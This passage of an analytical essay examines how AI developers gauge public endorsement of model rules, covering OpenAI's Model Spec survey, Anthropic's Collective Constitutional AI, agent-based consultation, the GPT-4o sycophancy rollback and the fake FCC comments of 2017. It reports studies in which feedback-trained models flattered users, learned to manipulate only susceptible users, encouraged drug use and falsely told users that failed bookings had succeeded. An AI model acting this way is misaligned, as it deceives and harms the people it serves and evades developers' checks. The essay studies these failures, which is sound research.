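Many participants also favoured more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, this matched what OpenAI already intended, but OpenAI postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

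The later releases fit this account. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey with several improvements in the entry for 12 September 2025, but don't list them. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still restricts erotica to contexts such as science, history and art, though OpenAI adds that it is exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. That version also has an example in which the model writes a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, with a note that pseudoscientific practices "can be critiqued". The example bears on the third area of disagreement, though it may not have come from the survey. The release-note entries for December 2025 and August 2026 mostly cover teenagers and minor clarifications, and announce no change on erotica for adults or tailored political content.

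The October text also helps to explain why OpenAI went against the survey respondents on political content. In one example, a parent with young daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change their mind. The model may offer relevant information and the usual arguments for the other candidate, but it must not tailor its persuasion to this voter. If it did, anyone could get around the rule against tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

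A survey participant could quite reasonably prefer the tailored answer to this prompt, because the user appears to be a voter who wants to test her own views. The harm would fall on other people, and mostly if many users did the same thing. OpenAI acknowledges that its study revealed individual preferences on specific prompts, which do not necessarily reflect such wider effects. Following participants' preference here could well have made the Model Spec worse, so OpenAI seems to have been right not to. But the same discretion would allow OpenAI to overrule participants for worse reasons.

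### Two ways of drafting a change

OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into new wording, both aimed at the biggest gaps between the participants and the ranker.

In the first approach, a researcher reviewed participants' preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified the participants' written explanations as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the intent behind each change. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But this approach takes a lot of research time, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to work well with many more participants.

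In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed edits to the Model Spec. The ranker re-ranked the responses under each edited text, and the process kept the edits that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. OpenAI gave the model conversations both in large batches and one at a time, and the proposals from the two methods overlapped substantially.

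The automated method directly optimises a proxy, the agreement between the ranker and the crowd. That agreement could rise in several ways without the values in the Model Spec improving. OpenAI hasn't reported that any of these happened, and its staff reviewed proposals before adopting them.

An edit could make the wording vaguer, for instance. OpenAI's own example of an ambiguous instruction is that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". A ranker applying this sentence has to fill in the details, and OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data related to human preferences. With a vaguer text, the ranking may therefore depend more on what people generally like and less on what the text requires. If the whole Model Spec were the sentence "Respond as most people would want", the ranker's choices might closely match those of the people surveyed,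 but the text would be almost useless to anyone who wanted to know how the model should behave.

OpenAI could test for this by having the ranker rank the responses without the Model Spec. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Model Spec would be adding only five percentage points of agreement. OpenAI's account of the study does not include this figure. Vagueness would also defeat one reason for publishing a specification. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what the model should refuse, and the model would be left to decide.

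The choice of prompts matters because an edit is tested only on those prompts. An edit that improves agreement on thirty conversations about elections could make the model worse at other kinds of conversation that weren't in the study. When a model tries many edits on the same rankings, the regressional form of Goodhart's law also applies, so agreement would probably be a little lower with new participants.

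Agreement would also rise if OpenAI recruited more people who already liked the text. A developer could do this by accident if it invited only people who still use its model. OpenAI didn't limit its study to current users, but it says that requiring participants to read English introduced some selection bias.

OpenAI itself lists several of these weaknesses, including the small sample, the influence of the prompts and the dependence on which model does the ranking. The most serious limitation for measuring endorsement may be that participants never saw the final proposals. They ranked answers, a researcher or a model inferred a rule from the rankings, and OpenAI's researchers revised the rule during internal review. OpenAI says that finding out whether people wanted a change would require going back to ask them about it and its effects on the model's behaviour. It also notes that participants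 didn't have to weigh one principle against another. For example, someone could support erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model.

### Leaving out what people disagree about

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution came closer to asking people about the text itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The sample was representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

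The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. Some of those removed as irrelevant were serious demands, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers left that one out because changing a constitution wouldn't enable the model to do it.

They then sorted participants into groups by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by what is called group-aware consensus:

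consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. The table uses invented statements and votes to show how the rule works when 80% of participants belong to group A.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Score | Included? |
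|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit mistakes | 87% | 87% | 87% | 0.76 | Yes |
| The AI should discourage gambling | 98% | 60% | 90% | 0.59 | No |
| The AI should refuse to tell jokes about religion | 90% | 15% | 75% | 0.14 | No |
| The AI should be willing to tell jokes about religion | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | No |

The statement about gambling has more support overall than the one about mistakes, but it fails because many people in the smaller group don't agree with it. Huang and colleagues' main argument for the rule is that it helps protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority". They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People may accept the outcome of a fair procedure even when they disagree with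 some of the principles it produces, and everyone using Polis had the same opportunity to vote and express a view.

The last two rows show a drawback of the rule. The groups disagree on jokes about religion, so the rule excludes both the statement and its opposite, and the constitution has nothing specific on the subject. When users ask for such jokes, the model's response then depends on more general principles, the rest of its training, or Anthropic's staff. Huang and colleagues found that on contentious topics the model trained on the public text tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. That may be a good approach, but it is hard to tell whether either group of voters would have chosen it.

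A rule like this also guarantees that both groups will like most of the individual statements in the finished text, so later approval of the text would be weak evidence that it had settled anything. Here, though, people already agreed a good deal before the researchers applied the rule. The median score across all statements was 0.70, which would mean about 84% agreement in each group if both groups agreed with the statements at the same rate.

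The exclusions matter for pragmatic success because people have less need for rules for living together where they already agree. The statement about jokes is more likely to concern a real conflict than the one about mistakes. But adopting either side's statement would impose it on the other side, and it may often be better for a constitution to leave such a question open. Huang and colleagues also mention the option of keeping all the statements and giving those with more support more weight in training. This would keep minority views in the text, but the model might then have to follow contradictory principles.

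### Criteria written by participants

Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up to OpenAI's survey preserved more of the disagreement. Besides ranking responses, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues released a full version that keeps conflicting criteria and a core version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

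The full and core versions differ on the prompt from the manager who didn't want to hire women. In the full version, the positively rated criteria include stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version contains neither. Its criteria are that the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage men-only advertising. The criterion about stereotypes partly satisfies the people who wanted an objection, but the core version doesn't settle whether the model should tell the manager that he is doing something wrong. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

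They also tested whether scores based on the criteria predict what people prefer. They asked 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project, to rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. A developer who quoted only the 75% figure would exaggerate how many people got the answer they wanted.

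The test was fairly hard because all three responses to each prompt were versions of one that the original participants had ranked first. The result for individual comparisons was about the same for new participants, who came from 31 countries, as for returning ones, which is some evidence that the criteria don't just reflect the peculiarities of the people who wrote them.

### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

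Surveys are slow, and few people have the time or knowledge to comment on every question a developer faces. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) investigates whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts the policy. In other systems, a model writes statements for a group of people to approve, but here people take no part in the discussion after the interview.

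The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, began with 1,000 discussions in which models also played the people. The agents had to write a policy for governing swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the results. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another, to make dissatisfaction more likely.

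Vague wording lets a written policy mention everyone's concerns without settling which comes first, whereas drawing up a budget requires settling it. The experiment doesn't show that real people would be as easy to satisfy, since language models may be more agreeable. But it suggests that a developer who wants informative endorsement should ask about trade-offs.

Another experiment, with 5,947 simulated discussions, tested what gives an agent influence. The researchers scored how much the final budget overlapped with the one each simulated person wanted. If a person wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25 for each, 20 percentage points are allocated differently, so the score is 80. Simulated people got a result closer to their wishes if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped.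 Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had the least. So giving everyone one agent isn't enough to give everyone an equal say.

The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three processes. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent represented them, and in the third, they gave their views to a single model that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the first two about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, which matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire. The averages on the ten-point scale give 53%.

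The evidence that the agents were faithful comes mainly from the people they represented, who generally agreed that their agent had described their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. There were also complaints, including one participant's that the others had "steamrolled" the agent. Participants could judge well whether an agent repeated what they had told it, but it is much harder to judge whether it made the concessions they would have made.

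People also change their minds during a discussion, and participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. A stricter test of faithfulness would have a person and her agent discuss the same topic separately and compare where they ended up. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings during a debate. If that happened in a public consultation, the agents could reach a consensus that the people they represented didn't share. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it, which seems right given how little anyone yet knows about such errors.

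### Agreement and consent

OpenAI begins its account of the 2025 survey by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave for everyone. But OpenAI chose the prompts, recruited the participants and decided which changes to adopt. LLMBase points out that the company keeps the final authority. In OpenAI's usual process, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from various departments approve the final version.

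This raises a question of legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept OpenAI's right to write the rules, including rules they dislike. OpenAI hopes that public input will make the process more legitimate, but worries that people may find a heavily automated process hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues base their case on fair procedure. Many political theorists also want people to exchange reasons before a decision, but participants in OpenAI's survey each ranked responses alone. However, critics have long observed that discussion favours people with more status and information, and the experiments with agents suggest that it can also favour whoever has the most stubborn representative.

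People can agree with a text without having consented to it. Suppose a landlord writes some house rules and later discovers that his tenants would have chosen 80% of them anyway. The tenants agree with most of the rules, but they have consented to them only if they knew what the rules were and could have refused them in a way that made a difference. OpenAI's participants knew they were giving opinions about how a model should respond, but they weren't deciding whether to accept the Model Spec.

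A better sample wouldn't solve this problem. A thousand well-chosen people can show roughly what hundreds of millions of users think, but they can't consent on the others' behalf. An elected representative has a better claim to do so because voters chose her and can remove her. Continuing to use ChatGPT arguably signals consent when people have a good alternative, but this doesn't cover people who are affected without using it. In one example in the OpenAI text, a user requests a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour called John to turn him against the mayor. John has an interest in whether the model writes it, though he may never have used ChatGPT.

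The survey falls short of the considered endorsement that Kitcher asks for, because participants judged individual answers and never the rules that OpenAI drew from them. A pragmatist might not mind very much, since a rule can protect John whether or not anyone consented to it. The ban on tailored political persuasion may be protecting him against the wishes of many of the people OpenAI surveyed.

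The survey seems more useful for finding problems than for confirming that a revision works. When people reject the answers that a passage requires, either the passage is bad or it guards against something they can't see from a single conversation, and both are worth knowing. High agreement is harder to interpret, for the reasons above. OpenAI could learn more by showing new participants the final wording, with examples of how the model would behave before and after the change, and by including people like John. It could also commit in advance to delaying any change that a clear majority opposed, which would give participants some power to refuse. They would still be predicting how well the new rule would work, and they could easily be wrong until they had lived with it for a while.

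## User approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users influence OpenAI's models more directly than the survey's participants did, because they can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down and OpenAI can train its models on the ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on such ratings. Users who tried the update in advance had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of the release because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

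The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI still held that position. The update changed the values the model showed in practice, and OpenAI relied heavily on user approval as evidence that the change was an improvement.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published a short account within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer account explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and popularity with users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

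The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has 10% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than a third of the weight, despite its lower score on the primary signal.

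Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which staff run without involving users, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers, who talk to new models at length, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

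OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and the testers' unease. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

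OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### How much the ratings explain

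The two accounts differ somewhat on the cause. In the first, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the second, which is more hedged, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

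Neither account gives a figure for how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI could have estimated this by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models. Even then, the result might have been unclear if the changes interacted, as OpenAI suspects. For example, if the model became sycophantic only when both the thumbs signal and the fresher data were added, removing either one would have eliminated the sycophancy, and it would be meaningless to assign a percentage to each.

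Approval's role in the launch decision is much clearer, since OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model. OpenAI used approval twice, first to train the model and then to check whether the training had worked. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them more, and an A/B test based on clicks will make that look like progress. The testers' impressions were a better check in this case because they didn't depend on clicks.

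Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored their feedback over the weekend of the release and later thanked everyone who had spoken up. A user who complains after two days that the model praises everything has noticed a pattern across many answers. That is a much better basis for judging a model's character than a thumbs-up, which is a reaction to a single answer, often given within seconds.

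### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI's accounts describe a model that became too agreeable in general. Earlier experiments had produced worse behaviour, including targeted manipulation and deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received their ratings, and was trained to make highly rated behaviour more likely.

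Users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or views on politics. The model almost always behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged some users to take drugs or commit violence. When the booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, which earned a good rating because they couldn't see the error.

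In those first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy, since many real people would presumably give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with nearly everyone else.

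The model learned from user feedback whom to manipulate. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which implied either that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, or that they could make their own decisions. Susceptible users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged drug use, while the others gave a thumbs-down, so training strengthened the encouragement only when the background contained signs of susceptibility. Williams and colleagues report that the exact signs don't matter, and that the targeting also occurred when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

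To see why so small a minority is enough, suppose that two of 100 users are susceptible, and that each thumbs-up counts as +1 and each thumbs-down as −1.

| What the model does | 98 other users | 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | +98 | −2 | 96 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | −98 | +2 | −96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | +98 | +2 | 100 |

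The last row has the highest total, so training pushes the model towards it. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a small improvement, and 98 of the 100 users would notice nothing.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in public datasets that teach models to give safe answers. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was gone.

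The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy-like conversations, the filter removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained.

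The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add, although it may have designed better ones. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises a further doubt about such tests, because none of the methods it reviewed involved asking people whether they perceived the answers as sycophantic.

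The experiments were limited to situations in which Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to appear, and they admit that one set-up, the advice on trying something harmful, is unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are small by current standards. They didn't use real users, partly for ethical reasons. The experiments show that ratings can reward targeted manipulation and that ordinary training can produce it, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial products. OpenAI reported no targeting in the GPT-4o case.

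### Wrong answers that sound right

Williams and colleagues cited another experiment as evidence that real people were vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They suspected that RLHF could make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right.

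Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question or completed a programming task, then compared their judgments with the known solutions. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs, according to a published summary of the results.

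This evidence now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found major bugs. They think these made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game, and that much of the reported effect may be due to them. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. (Micah Carroll, one of the three, had also been a lead author of the work with simulated users, so he was undermining a result that had supported his own.)

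One corrected experiment can't show that the effect never occurs. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But 24.1% and 18.3% shouldn't be used as estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### Advice about quarrels

There is better evidence from real people on a different question, how flattery affects those who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but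 the models on average took the poster's side in 51% of cases. These tests date from 2025, and developers have since replaced some of the models.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a model over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

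| Effect of the supportive replies, compared with critical ones | First imagined-dispute experiment (804 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the supportive model more. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists the three statements combined to measure willingness to repair: that one should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

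This is close to the failure of responsiveness that Kitcher regards as the underlying problem. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Participants who received them were less inclined to respond to that person, and they rated the model higher. The other person could not rate either model. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two models would choose the one that left more quarrels unrepaired.

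One weakness of the design is the lack of a neutral model. Cheng and colleagues compared support with outright disapproval, so the criticism may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. They acknowledge this, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as mild support. More apologies also may not have been better in the third experiment, because the real conflicts were ambiguous and some participants may have been right. The experiments measured only what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later made up.

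Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic model did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. The two findings can both be true, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But the result suggests that a single flattering conversation does less harm than the comparison with a critical model implies.

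Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and others were assigned no model. By the end, those with the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers think the sycophantic model made participants feel understood with so little effort that the people in their lives seemed less satisfying by comparison.

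This is a small effect on a secondary measure, and three weeks is a short time. The trend in approval is perhaps more important. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users of the sycophantic model continued to find it more helpful than users of the neutral model found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. At least over three weeks, then, waiting longer to ask users whether they were satisfied wouldn't have revealed the problem, although asking about the rest of their lives did reveal something.

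### Whose wants should count

So far the problem has been that people approve of things that are bad for them or for others. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a harder case, in which the system changes what people want.

In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her later satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more easily than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

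Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a mathematical model in which a person's state of mind can change, and each state of mind scores the system's actions differently. Their simplest example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob would score this at −100 in his natural state, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system does better over three steps by exposing him every time, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises Bob's approval, as he scores it at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

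One possible response is to count only Bob's original preferences. That protects him if he starts out in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. The same rule would stop a chatbot from helping someone grow out of unhealthy habits of thought that she currently endorses. Counting only final preferences has the opposite fault, since it would class the assistant's treatment of Alice as a success.

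Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The mathematics alone can't identify the bad cases either. Suppose Bob is a boy who hates his first piano lesson and later loves playing. The numbers could be the same, but most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him.

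Elster's test for adaptive preferences doesn't solve this either, because the converted Bob can have ordinary news whenever he likes but prefers the conspiracy theories.

The pragmatic standard gives a partial answer, because it concerns problems that people have in living together. If the converted Bob starts accusing his neighbours of being part of a plot, we can say that he has created a problem for them without deciding whether his old or new preferences are right. Alice's case is harder because her diet mostly affects her. It matters whether her wants changed because she learned something, and her satisfaction counts for much less if the assistant played down the risks. To tell these cases apart, we need a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and we can't get that from a satisfaction score.

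Carroll and colleagues are not very worried about the lack of a general solution. They argue that people help their friends in acceptable ways even though their friends' wants change, and that AI systems may be able to do the same. That may be right, but AI systems, unlike friends, can be trained on millions of ratings to find whatever satisfies people most.

### What ratings are good for

User ratings still have value. Users give them for free and in huge numbers, on subjects that no test designer would have thought of. OpenAI still describes them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If a model starts misreading a common tax form, thousands of users may give its answers a thumbs-down before any tester notices the error.

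Ratings are also more reliable on some subjects than on others. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on people's preferences works well when they can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or a program that runs, but badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the consequences come later.

Users can also be right to approve of a supportive answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many users complained about flattery, and some tested for it by proposing ideas they knew were bad. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped them. Some of them may be in Alice's position, but comfort can be a real benefit to someone who has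 no one else to talk to. Developers who removed all warmth to avoid sycophancy would let these users down.

A sensible approach would be to treat a thumbs-down mainly as a reason to read the conversation, and to be much more careful about rewarding a thumbs-up, particularly for personal advice. Practice seems to have moved only partly in this direction. OpenAI has given testers' judgments more weight in launch decisions, but it does not say in either of its accounts that it will stop training on users' clicks. Anderson and colleagues write that developers still mostly train assistants on immediate preferences, and that commercial pressure to keep users engaged encourages this.

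Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the model should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and developers would measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards users' goals. The mode would be optional to avoid paternalism, which is a reasonable aim, but making it optional limits what it could achieve. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

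Measuring regret would still catch some failures that clicks miss, but it would work less well where the model had changed what users wanted. A user who drops a friend after a chatbot takes her side may not regret it a month later, so the developer would have to ask the friend as well.

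## Public comments on net neutrality in 2017

Unlike the people who rated GPT-4o's answers, many of the people who appeared to support the repeal of net neutrality in 2017 knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names. Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules under President Obama. Under President Trump, it proposed to scrap them, asked the public for comments, and received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York Attorney General's office had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

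This agreement was manufactured by impersonation. Unlike researchers who simulate participants, impersonators don't disclose what they are doing, and they need only a list of names to manufacture agreement without having to persuade real participants.

### Why agencies ask for comments

US federal agencies publish thousands of proposed rules every year. They nearly always have to invite comments before adopting one, and they must consider the comments they receive. The process is useful mainly because officials can learn from it. If a rule would phase out gas water heaters, one plumber who writes that the electric replacement doesn't fit in a standard cupboard may tell officials something new, but a thousand copies of her letter would add little.

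Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs this process, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments with useful substance. But they also think totals can provide a "social barometer" of support or opposition. *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation of the FCC comments, reports that agencies encourage this reading by often publishing tallies. Reporters can also quote a total much more easily than they can summarise the arguments in thousands of letters.

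Even an official total can be badly wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the government's website regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the proposal had received about 164,000.

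### From contract to comment

The largest set of fake comments against net neutrality came from a $4.2 million campaign run through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T and Comcast (Common Dreams, 2021). The campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. It relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. These companies were supposed to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes entries and ask them to join the campaign, but nearly all of the companies made up the responses.

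One chain of contractors is especially well documented, in the 2019 investigation and in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, which covers the Attorney General's findings:

1. Broadband for America hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, who brought in a consultancy called Media Bridge. It advertised its expertise in "overwhelming government agencies".
2. Media Bridge hired LCX Digital, a small advertising company that promised to place advertisements online and collect people's names, contact details and consent.
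3. LCX claimed that more than 1.5 million people had signed up. In fact it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a data breach that a hacker had publicised in 2016. Most of the rest came from an earlier FCC campaign.
4. Media Bridge attached comments to the names. Some were copies of a few prewritten statements, and a computer had produced others by varying the words in a template.
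5. Media Bridge's founder uploaded the comments through a system that the FCC had set up for large batches.

Reed's company said its vendors had assured it that they checked all names and addresses. Media Bridge denied fraud and said it had submitted the comments openly under its own name. The Attorney General found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. The companies didn't need to ask for fraud, because the lead generators had targets to meet and copying a person's name was far cheaper than persuading that person to agree.

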